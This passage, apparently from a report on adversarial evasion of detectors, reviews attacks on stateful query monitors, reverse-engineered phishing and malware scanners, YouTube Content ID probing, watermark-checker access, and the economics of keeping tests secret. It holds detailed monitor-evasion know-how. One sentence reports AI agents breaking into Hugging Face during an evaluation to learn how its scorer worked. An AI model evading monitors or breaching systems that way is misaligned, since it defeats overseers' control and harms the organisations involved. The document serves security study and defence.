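‖e₁ − e₂‖² + max(0, m² − ‖e₃ − e₄‖²),

where e₁ and e₂ are the encodings of a picture and a slightly altered version of it, e₃ and e₄ are the encodings of two different pictures, and m is a fixed margin. The first term brings similar pictures together, and the second pushes different ones apart until they are at least m away from each other.

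They measured the protection by counting how many times an attack was detected before it succeeded, since the attacker loses an account each time. The Boundary attack was detected 288 times on average and NES 6,377 times. They conclude that an attacker using these methods would need at least 200 accounts to produce a single adversarial example.

Both figures are almost exactly the number of queries divided by 51. The monitor needs 50 stored queries before it can flag anything, so it caught these attacks at nearly the first opportunity each time. This is good detection, but it also means that an attack with fewer queries needs proportionally fewer accounts. Feng, Hooda and colleagues (2023), in *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure Against Black-box Attacks*, later ran six attacks against this monitor and needed between 2 and 21 accounts, with success rates of at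 least 98%. The attacks that needed only two or three accounts, Square and SurFree, accepted any wrong label. With a yes-or-no detector there is only one wrong answer, so these low figures are probably the more relevant ones. (Square also relies on scores, but SurFree needs only labels.)

The monitor would also close some honest customers' accounts. Chen and colleagues set its threshold to flag 0.1% of the training pictures if someone submitted them in random order. If each honest query has a 0.1% chance of triggering a ban, a customer who makes 1,000 queries has a 63% chance of losing the account. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a real service may need a lower rate.

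### Disguising the queries

Chen and colleagues also attacked their own defence with a method they call query blinding. The attacker changes each query so that it looks different to the monitor but should still get the same label from the classifier. The researchers tried simple changes, such as rotating the picture or adjusting its brightness, and also trained a neural network to make a picture look very different while keeping its label.

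Changing the brightness raised the success rate of a modified NES attack to 55%, but the monitor still detected it about once every 51 queries. The trained network had a higher success rate, 76%, and triggered an average of 97 detections. The same attack would have triggered only 12 detections if the monitor had compared raw pixels instead of encodings.

The encoder is secret, but each ban reveals something about it. An attacker can make 50 queries, follow them with others that each have about a 1 in 18 chance of triggering a ban, and note which one does. Chen and colleagues calculate that this yields about 5.6 bits per account. An operator can reduce the leak by delaying the ban until the number of queries reaches the next power of two. If nobody makes more than 2²⁰ queries, a ban can come at only 21 points and reveals at most log₂ 21 ≈ 4.4 bits. But the attacker may then get up to twice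 as many queries from each account.

They also considered an attacker who somehow knows which query would trigger a detection and waits to send it until the monitor has deleted the earlier queries. If the monitor keeps queries for 100 hours, avoiding 97 detections takes more than a year. If it keeps the last 10,000 queries, the attacker can push out the old ones with random pictures, which costs about $1,500 in total. For an attack that triggers only two detections, the wait falls to about eight days and the cost to about $30.

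### Monitoring all accounts together

An attacker with many accounts can defeat a monitor that examines each account separately. *Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a 328-query attack in which the attacker opens a new account after each ban. The monitor stops six queries, and the classifier answers the other 322. The attacker can avoid bans by making only 30 queries from each account.

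Putting everyone's queries into one store would solve this, but searching it with Chen and colleagues' method is slow. With a million stored pictures, the search took about 240 times as long as the classification. Blacklight makes the search much faster by reducing each picture to a fingerprint. It rounds the pixel values, applies a one-way cryptographic function to many overlapping stretches of pixels, and keeps 50 of the results. Small changes to a picture leave many of these results unchanged. If a new fingerprint shares more than a set fraction of its results with any stored one, Blacklight rejects the query, no matter which account sent it.

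Li and colleagues tested the defense against eight attacks. It detected seven of them within 2 to 9 queries and the Boundary attack within 50 on average. Rejecting the detected queries reduced the success rate of every attack to 0%, even when the attacker kept submitting queries.

A public watermark checker that compares each query with a store of past queries from all users could mistake ordinary uploads for an attack, because many people may upload slightly different copies of the same popular picture. It might have to reuse its earlier verdict instead of rejecting the query. Feng and colleagues measured a false-alarm rate of 0.2% for Blacklight on about a million pictures from a research collection, but that rate may not apply to this kind of traffic.

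### The monitor as a second hidden test

An attacker can learn from a rejection that the monitor treats the new query as too similar to an earlier one. OARS, a strategy from Feng and colleagues, uses early queries to estimate how far apart queries must be to get through. It then runs an existing attack with that spacing and replaces any query that the monitor still rejects. It uses no information about which monitor is in place, or whether there is one.

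They tested three monitors that reject queries: Blacklight, an image monitor called PIHA, and IIoT-SDA, which protects a malware classifier. The table gives the highest success rate among six attacks in each case, since an attacker can choose which one to use.

| Monitor and data | Stops at first rejection | Replaces rejected queries | Also learns the spacing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blacklight, CIFAR-10 | 0% | 79% | 99% |
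| Blacklight, ImageNet | 0% | 71% | 100% |
| Blacklight, faces | 0% | 93% | 100% |
| PIHA, CIFAR-10 | 29% | 90% | 99% |
| PIHA, ImageNet | 28% | 100% | 100% |
| PIHA, faces | 39% | 100% | 100% |
| IIoT-SDA, malware | 91% | 97% | 100% |

Most of the increase from 0% to almost 100% against Blacklight came from trying a different query after each rejection, not from learning the monitor's rule. Learning the spacing mattered more for attacks that estimate slopes. NES, one such attack, failed every time against Blacklight when it only replaced rejected queries, but succeeded at least 99% of the time once it had learned the spacing.

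Blacklight didn't make the attack much more expensive either. On CIFAR-10, NES needed about 1,540 queries instead of roughly 900. Across all the attacks, Feng and colleagues put the largest extra cost at about $18 per adversarial example.

Changing Blacklight's settings didn't help much. A stricter similarity threshold raised its false alarm rate from 0.2% to 0.9%, and all six attacks still succeeded more than 63% of the time. In each of four other configurations, at least one attack succeeded 99% of the time. When Blacklight and PIHA ran together, attacks succeeded 63% to 95% of the time.

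A stateful monitor is itself a detector, with similarity to earlier queries as its statistic. An attacker who can tell when it rejects a query can search for its threshold, just as they can with the detector it protects. In these experiments, the attacker didn't need to know the exact rule and only had to assume that more widely spaced queries cause fewer rejections. Blacklight's one-way function stops an attacker from working backwards from a fingerprint, but OARS doesn't require this step.

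All the monitors Feng and colleagues tested compare queries with one another. A metadetector that looks for queries near the boundary uses different evidence. Spacing the queries more widely might not evade it, because a large random change to a picture with many dimensions can leave the detector's statistic almost the same. Combining the two approaches could be worthwhile, although an attacker could learn to evade the combination too.

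### Misleading answers

OARS relies on noticing when queries are rejected, so an operator could return a misleading answer instead of a rejection. *The Adaptive Arms Race* (Tsingenopoulos, Rimmer and colleagues, 2023) studies this for image classifiers. When the monitor suspects an attack, the classifier returns its second most likely label and gives no sign that the query was flagged.

The latest version of the paper reports a test of Blacklight without an explicit rejection signal. Against an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier, the OARS version of the BAGS attack succeeded 1% of the time, and the OARS version of the HopSkipJump attack 50%. The paper's own versions of these attacks, which adjust their settings by trial and reward, succeeded 98% and 78% of the time. Attackers could therefore still learn about the monitor when its rejections were hidden, though not in the way OARS does.

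Tsingenopoulos and colleagues built a monitor that also learns. It encodes each query and gives a misleading answer if the encoding falls within a certain distance, which it keeps adjusting, of the last query it flagged as part of an attack. When the attacker and the monitor learned at the same time, the attacks succeeded between 1% and 36% of the time in the runs that went best for the attacker. When the attacker trained against a monitor that had finished learning, the highest success rates were 30% on CIFAR-10 and 39% on MNIST. Those attacks were allowed at most 5,000 queries per picture, and they found that the damage continued to fall with larger budgets.

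The misdirection had little effect on honest users in these tests, lowering the classifiers' accuracy by about half a percentage point at most. The operator of a yes-or-no detector has to be more careful. Telling a spammer that a spam message is clean is harmless on a test page, but in a working filter it means delivering the message. The safe misleading answer is "flagged", though it turns every mistake by the monitor into a false alarm.

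### Three monitors from the next round

Several later monitors were claimed to reduce the success rate of OARS to 0%. Ali, Azad and colleagues retested three of them in *On Evaluating Stateful Defence Models against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2026). GWAD tracks how each query differs from the one before. QPA groups similar queries into networks and searches for suspicious networks. AdvQDet compares pictures using a specially trained encoder and, when it detects a possible attack, repeats the answer it gave to the most similar earlier picture.

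Most of the original tests limited the total Euclidean distance of the attacker's changes. Ali and colleagues instead limited the largest change to any pixel, and GWAD and QPA proved vulnerable. AdvQDet resisted the existing attacks of this kind, so the researchers designed a new one, DazzlePatch. In each query, it surrounds the centre of the target picture with the border of a different, unrelated picture. The attack alters only the centre and restores the original border at the end.

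DazzlePatch succeeded on 39% of pictures when it could change each pixel by up to 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, the limit in AdvQDet's original evaluation. The rate rose to 54% with a limit of 0.07 and to 75.5% with 0.09. The attack was allowed 22 restarts per picture, and a picture counted as defeated if any run succeeded. Restarts are realistic because a monitor can't store queries forever. If it cleared its memory every day, an attacker could make 22 attempts in about three weeks. However, the attack uses the classifier's scores, so these results don't show how well it would do against a service that returns only verdicts.

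DazzlePatch works for much the same reason as query blinding. It changes a picture in a way that affects the monitor but has little effect on the classifier. To prevent this, a monitor would have to treat two pictures as similar whenever the classifier handles them in much the same way, without also linking many unrelated honest queries. Ali and colleagues found that also cropping and resizing each picture at random before classifying it reduced attack success rates by up to 26.5%.

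### Attacks that the monitor never sees

A monitor can't detect an attack run on the attacker's own computer. Chen and colleagues made adversarial examples using a separate CIFAR-10 classifier and submitted only the finished images. Between 59% and 74% of these fooled an undefended classifier when any wrong label counted as success, and 19% did when the attacker needed a particular label.

They therefore recommend combining the monitor with ensemble adversarial training, in which the classifier also learns from adversarial examples made for other networks. This reduced the success rates to 14–16% for attacks seeking any wrong label and 1% for attacks seeking a particular one. It also raised the error rate on ordinary pictures from 7.8% to 14.6%, which is about the same as the success rate of attacks seeking any wrong label.

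An attacker may need some queries to build a private copy, but those queries don't have to resemble one another. Mahmood and colleagues used ordinary training pictures. At the 0.1% false-alarm rate that Chen and colleagues chose, submitting all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training pictures would trigger only about 50 detections. An earlier monitor, PRADA, was meant to catch this kind of copying by checking whether the distances between an account's queries follow a bell curve, but Chen and colleagues point out that an attacker can restore the curve by adding dummy queries.

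Keeping the type of test secret can make query limits more effective, because an attacker who doesn't know the type has more reason to use the real detector, where the operator can count and examine the queries. An attacker who can build a private copy of the detector escapes the limits, as Comesaña and Pérez-González did in BOWS.

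## Secret tests in deployed systems, and the case for keeping them secret

Operators of deployed detectors usually publish little about their tests, but outsiders have sometimes worked out a good deal about them. Some submitted inputs and observed the results. Others reverse-engineered a copy of the detector on their own computers, so the operator had no queries to count.

### Eighty-two uploads to YouTube

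YouTube's Content ID system looks for copyrighted material in uploaded videos. It computes a fingerprint of the sound, a short summary meant to stay much the same when the sound changes slightly, and compares it with recordings from rights holders. YouTube says that after a match, the rights holder can block the video, earn money from it or track its viewers. In 2009 outsiders didn't know what the fingerprint measured or how close a match had to be, but anyone could upload a video and see whether the system flagged it.

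A user named Scott Smitelli did this with 82 videos containing altered versions of one song. According to the digital-rights group EFF, he found that the system scanned every new upload, whatever its title, and generally found a match within minutes. It could still match the song despite some noise and some change in pitch or tempo, though its results weren't always consistent. He needed so few uploads because he searched for the decision boundary along only a few directions he chose, such as speed and background noise.

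Benedetto's *Analyzing YouTube's Audio Fingerprinter* quotes a passage reporting that the system missed the song when Smitelli muted its first 30 seconds, but caught it when he kept those 30 seconds and muted the rest. Perhaps the system fingerprinted only the start of each upload, or perhaps its reference recording covered only the start of the song. These two uploads can't show which explanation is right, but someone who only wants to evade the system doesn't need to know.

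Smitelli also got past the system in a way that did not involve the fingerprint, so keeping the test secret could not have prevented it. In *YouTube vs. Fair Use*, he recalls uploading an unaltered copy of "Stairway to Heaven", which the system blocked. He disputed the claim, and YouTube unblocked the video pending the rights holder's reply. More than a year later, the rights holder still had not replied.

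YouTube has since changed Content ID, though it hasn't tied the changes to Smitelli. It announced better matching of cropped and mirrored videos, and in 2015 Google received a patent, Postelnicu, Bernstein and Sharifi's *System and method for adding pitch shift resistance to an audio fingerprint* (2015), on a way to handle pitch shifting, which Smitelli had tried. The patent doesn't prove that Content ID uses this method. But patents are public, so an operator who applies for one gives up some secrecy in return for legal protection.

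### Detectors that run on the user's computer

Smitelli had to go through YouTube for every verdict. An operator loses this control over queries when the detector runs on the user's own machine, as Google's phishing filter does in the Chrome browser. Google stored the filter's features only as hashes, the outputs of a one-way function, to keep the features and weights secret. However, anyone can hash a guess and check whether the result matches a stored hash, as often as they like and without contacting Google.

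Liang, Su and colleagues, in *Cracking Classifiers for Evasion* (2016), worked out the algorithm behind Google's phishing filter and 84.8% of its scoring rules. They then altered 100 real phishing pages, all of which got past the filter. Google later added a second classifier that examines an image of the page, but Miao, Feng and colleagues, in *A Good Fishman Knows All the Angles* (2023), found that the 2016 technique still defeated the older classifier. Google may have chosen to rely on the new classifier instead of repairing the old one.

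Another example is CylancePROTECT, a malware scanner from BlackBerry that extracts features from a file and passes them to a machine-learning model, which scores the file (BlackBerry, 2019). The security firm Skylight Cyber analysed the engine and the model, and noticed that the model relied heavily on strings (pieces of text inside a file) and was strongly biased towards files that resembled one video game. Adding strings from the game to a malicious file made it look harmless to the scanner. TechTarget's *Researchers fool Cylance AI antimalware with 'simple' bypass* reports that this worked on all of the top ten malware programs of May 2019 and on nearly 90% of a larger sample of 384.

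Skylight published its findings on 18 July 2019 without telling Cylance first, according to Loeb's *Skylight Says Cylance Can Be Bypassed; Cylance Says, 'Not So Fast, There!'* (2019). BlackBerry denied that the bypass was universal. It said it had already fixed its cloud scoring and that new software for customers' machines would follow within days. Spring, writing for the vulnerability centre CERT/CC, dates the patch to 21 July. However, Skylight Cyber reported in a 7 September update to *Cylance, I Kill You!* (2019) that the bypass still worked on the home edition.

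The same update named the game and published the list of strings. Skylight had kept both secret for seven weeks, which made the bypass harder to copy. Afterwards, anyone could use the list without analysing the scanner.

A test can also leak through staff who change jobs, partners who receive the software, or intruders, and limiting queries prevents none of these leaks. In August 2026, METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, judged that AI agents that had broken into the company Hugging Face during a security evaluation were mainly trying to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked.

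### Who may query a watermark detector in 2026

Google first opened its SynthID checking portal only to early testers, with a waiting list for journalists, media professionals and researchers (Google, *SynthID Detector*). In May 2026, Richardson and Kohli reported in *Making it easier to understand how content was created and edited* that people had already used the Gemini app's version of the check 50 million times, and announced that Google was adding it to Search that day and to Chrome over the following weeks. Google can count each account's queries in the Gemini app because users have to sign in (Google, *Verify AI-generated images, videos, and audio*).

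Google has been slower to open the portal itself. EBU Spotlight (2026), in a survey of detectors after the summer of 2026, still describes it as a tool for early testers and fact-checking journalists. Applicants must fill in Google DeepMind's *SynthID Detector onboarding form*, which accepts only active journalists and verification professionals with a corporate e-mail address. Google DeepMind says it uses the address to manage onboarding and confirm that applicants work as journalists. Applicants must also link the address to a Google account "for security reasons for SynthID", which the form doesn't explain.

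One possible reason is that the portal, unlike the public tools, highlights the parts of a picture most likely to carry the watermark. An attacker who saw these highlights for every query would learn much more from each one than from a yes or a no. But Google doesn't give this as its reason, and it doesn't mention probing on the form.

An attack on a yes-or-no check is hard to notice by volume alone because there are so many honest users. A boundary search of 57,000 queries would be about one in 900 of the 50 million checks, and an attacker could spread it over many accounts. Automated access is a greater risk. InfoQ (2026) reports that organizations have to register with Google for early access to an API, which lets programs submit queries.

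Google's partners also decide who can query. OpenAI began adding SynthID to its pictures in May 2026 and opened a public checking page, then offered API access on 31 July, according to OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026). The tool covers only content from OpenAI's systems. Probing it would help an attacker against Google's detector only to the extent that the two share a decoder or keys.

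OpenAI also limits what an evader gains by removing a watermark. People can strip watermarks and metadata, so when OpenAI's tool finds neither, the result is inconclusive and doesn't rule out that the picture came from OpenAI. An evader therefore can't use the result to show that the picture is genuine.

Public access lets outsiders find weaknesses without knowing the design. Meta released a scanner for its watermark in the summer of 2026, and in July a Reuters analysis found that the scanner missed some of Meta's AI-generated pictures after cropping. Meta replied that the tool was a preview and that heavy cropping can remove the signal, as EBU Spotlight reports. The journalists only had to make a few ordinary edits to pictures they knew came from Meta's tools. Some internet users also offer programs that they claim remove SynthID, but their claims aren't evidence that the programs work.

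### What real attackers do

Researchers, journalists and a YouTube user made most of the discoveries above, and criminals may behave differently. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) looked for signs that criminals use the methods in the research literature, many of which calculate a classifier's gradient, or slope. They searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about AI failures, and found no real incident that stemmed from adversarial examples.

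Apruzzese and his co-authors then obtained data from a security company's deep-learning phishing detector. In July 2022 the detector was uncertain about 9,000 pages, which lay close to its decision boundary, so experts had to examine them by hand. Most of these pages were unlike anything in the training data. In a small subset of the others, the researchers found tricks that phishers have used for decades.

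This covers only pages the detector had trouble with, not pages it confidently passed. An attacker who was very good at evasion might never have appeared among the 9,000. Apruzzese and colleagues accept that real attackers might compute gradients, but say nobody can yet prove that they do.

They also examined a 2021 contest in which entrants altered phishing pages to get past a hidden detector, using as few queries as possible. The winning team needed 320 queries but was the last to submit. The team that submitted first needed 608 and came third. Both relied only on what they knew about phishing. Counting queries therefore leaves out a large part of what an attack requires, which is people's time. They found 88 papers on attacking or defending machine learning at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021. Only three of these gave a cost in money, and none counted human effort.

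Some operators hide much more than the test. Facebook's spam detector has four layers, and the first ones are meant to block attacks at scale, including those that rely on many queries. Few events reach the last layer, where deep learning is most useful. The outcome depends on several layers and is delayed, so a spammer whose message disappears may not know which layer removed it, or whether machine learning was involved. Apruzzese and colleagues call such systems invisible. The boundary searches that worked on watermark detectors need a clear verdict for each query, which an invisible system doesn't provide.

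Network intrusion detectors, which watch traffic for signs of a break-in, are similar. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) points out that operators don't design them for outsiders to query, and considers the most practical attack to be simple changes that need neither queries nor knowledge of the model. Even where outsiders can query, laboratory results may exaggerate the danger. *Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks* notes that recent studies claim success rates above 95% with fewer than 1,000 queries. It finds such attacks less effective on commercial image-recognition services and attributes the difference to several common mistakes in the studies.

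Cheap tactics also have limits. *SpacePhish* (Apruzzese, Conti and Yuan, 2022) tested realistic changes to phishing pages, which typically reduced the detectors' performance by 3–10%. It describes some detectors as immune to its most realistic attacks because the change in performance wasn't statistically significant, but that doesn't establish immunity, since an experiment can miss a small effect. Even a 3% reduction could help an attacker who sends thousands of pages and pays almost nothing to alter them.

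This evidence has mixed implications for secrecy. Hiding the test doesn't hinder someone who uses decades-old tricks without knowing what the test is, but publishing it could show that person which tricks were worth trying. Apruzzese and colleagues argue that defences have value even if they work only against attackers with limited knowledge, because such attackers are more common in practice.

### Why documented cases can mislead

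Documented evasions are a biased sample. A criminal who has found a reliable way past a filter has good reason to keep quiet, and the operator may never notice or may prefer not to publicize it, so the lack of criminal cases makes secret tests look stronger than they are. The published research has the opposite bias, because researchers want to publish successful attacks and have little to gain from reporting failed ones.

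Many cases that people call real attacks also involve no criminals. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviews examples mainly from a case list kept by the research organization MITRE. In some, academics attacked realistic or even live systems without malice, so it is unclear who would want to carry out the attack and how large the risk is.

Nobody can observe the same system both with and without secrecy. If BlackBerry had published its model, criminals might have found the bias towards the video game sooner, or reviewers might have found it before the product went on sale. We can't tell which from the Cylance case. BOWS came closest to a comparison because its organizers published the algorithm halfway through, but other things changed at the same time.

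### The argument from cost and delay

Operators argue that keeping a test secret slows attackers down, even if it doesn't stay secret. Casual attackers give up or choose an easier target. More determined ones have to probe the detector, which gives the operator a chance to notice them and change the test before they have gained much.

Dusko Pavlovic defends a form of security through secrecy in *Gaming Security by Obscurity* (2011). Modern cryptography assumes that attackers have limited computing power but will find any practical method of breaking the system. Pavlovic questions the second assumption, because real attackers also have a limited ability to work things out. A defender could benefit from being hard to understand, and could also study attackers' probes and adapt to their methods. The defender's aim is then to learn faster than the attacker rather than to keep a secret forever.

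Peter Swire's *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* (2004) sets out when hiding a defence is likely to work. A pit covered with leaves may catch the first attacker, but it's much less useful once others have seen someone fall in. Hiding works best when attacks are few, attackers learn little from each attack and don't talk to each other, and the defender can easily change the defence. Swire argues that computer security often fails to meet these conditions, because attackers can attack the same product repeatedly and share what they find.

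Content ID does badly on most of them. Smitelli could upload as often as he needed, got an answer within minutes and published the results. Facebook's layered filter does better because a spammer learns little from each attempt. Secrecy should be most useful for a detector that guards a single building or company, where a failed attempt might lead to an arrest and attackers have no other copy to practise on.

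The argument also depends on the operator finding out about an attack in time. BlackBerry responded within three days, but only after Skylight had made the bypass public. A criminal who found the same bypass wouldn't have published it, and BlackBerry couldn't have seen the criminal searching for it because the scanner ran on customers' machines.

### A toy calculation

A toy calculation with invented numbers shows how these considerations interact. Suppose that learning a detector's test takes ten days and costs $5,000. After that, an attacker can get 100 messages a day past the detector, each worth $2. The operator replaces the test every T days, and the attacker then has to start again. If k attackers share the cost of learning the test, each attacker's profit in dollars between one change and the next is

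200(T − 10) − 5,000/k.

If the test is public, we assume the attacker needs no time or money to learn it and earns 200T. The table shows the profit per attacker in each case.

| Operator changes the test every | Test is public | Test is secret, one attacker | Test is secret, ten attackers share the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | $6,000 | −$1,000 | $3,500 |
| 90 days | $18,000 | $11,000 | $15,500 |
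| 365 days | $73,000 | $66,000 | $70,500 |

A lone attacker breaks even when T is 35 days. If the operator changes the test every 30 days, learning it isn't worthwhile, and secrecy prevents all 3,000 evasions that would otherwise happen in that time. If the operator changes it every 90 days, the attacker goes ahead, and secrecy prevents only the first ten days' evasions, 1,000 out of 9,000. The value of secrecy therefore depends much more on whether it keeps the attacker from starting than on how long it delays them.

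Sharing reduces the break-even point to 12.5 days, so an operator who had been safe with monthly changes would need about 30 changes a year. This might be affordable if a change means replacing a key, but not if it means designing a new type of test. At $50,000 per design, even a dozen changes a year would cost $600,000, which would make sense only if the operator were losing a lot to evasion.

The attacker could also alter each message and resubmit it until it passes, without learning the test. If this costs 50 cents per message, the attacker makes $1.50 on each, or $4,500 in 30 days. Changing the test more often doesn't reduce that profit unless the new tests are harder to evade by trial and error. To stop this attacker, the operator has to raise the cost of trial and error above $2 per message, for example with quotas or account bans. In this example, secrecy and frequent changes are useful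 only when combined with such limits.

### What a secret test costs its operator

Once outsiders know how to remove a watermark, replacing it protects only new content, and Richardson and Kohli count over 100 billion images and videos that already carry SynthID. Chrome's older phishing classifier had no such backlog, but it was still vulnerable to the published technique after seven years.

Hiding a test also keeps outsiders from checking it, which affects more people than attackers. EFF accused Warner Music Group of using Content ID to block videos that made clear fair use of its songs, and Smitelli's tests were useful partly because they showed the public what the system would catch. People who rely on a watermark checker similarly need to know which edits can make it miss a watermark. They learned part of this about Meta's scanner only because Reuters tested it.

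Apruzzese and colleagues add that researchers have trouble learning from experiments on real systems when they can't see inside them. They suggest that companies release schematics, pay rewards to people who report flaws and make it easier for researchers to work with them. A schematic could show how a detector's layers fit together without revealing its weights or thresholds, though it might still help an attacker guess the type of test.

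Gmail's malware detection uses a machine-learning model to identify each attachment's file type and send the file to a suitable scanner. Google had published this model but kept the rest of the system secret. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) shows that changing 13 bytes of a malicious file fooled the public model in 90% of cases, so the file could go to the wrong scanner. Keeping the scanners secret gave little protection when a file never reached the right one. The researchers also developed a stronger version of the model, against which a well-resourced attacker succeeded only 20% of the time even after changing 50 bytes. They worked with Google's engineers, and Gmail now uses the stronger model.
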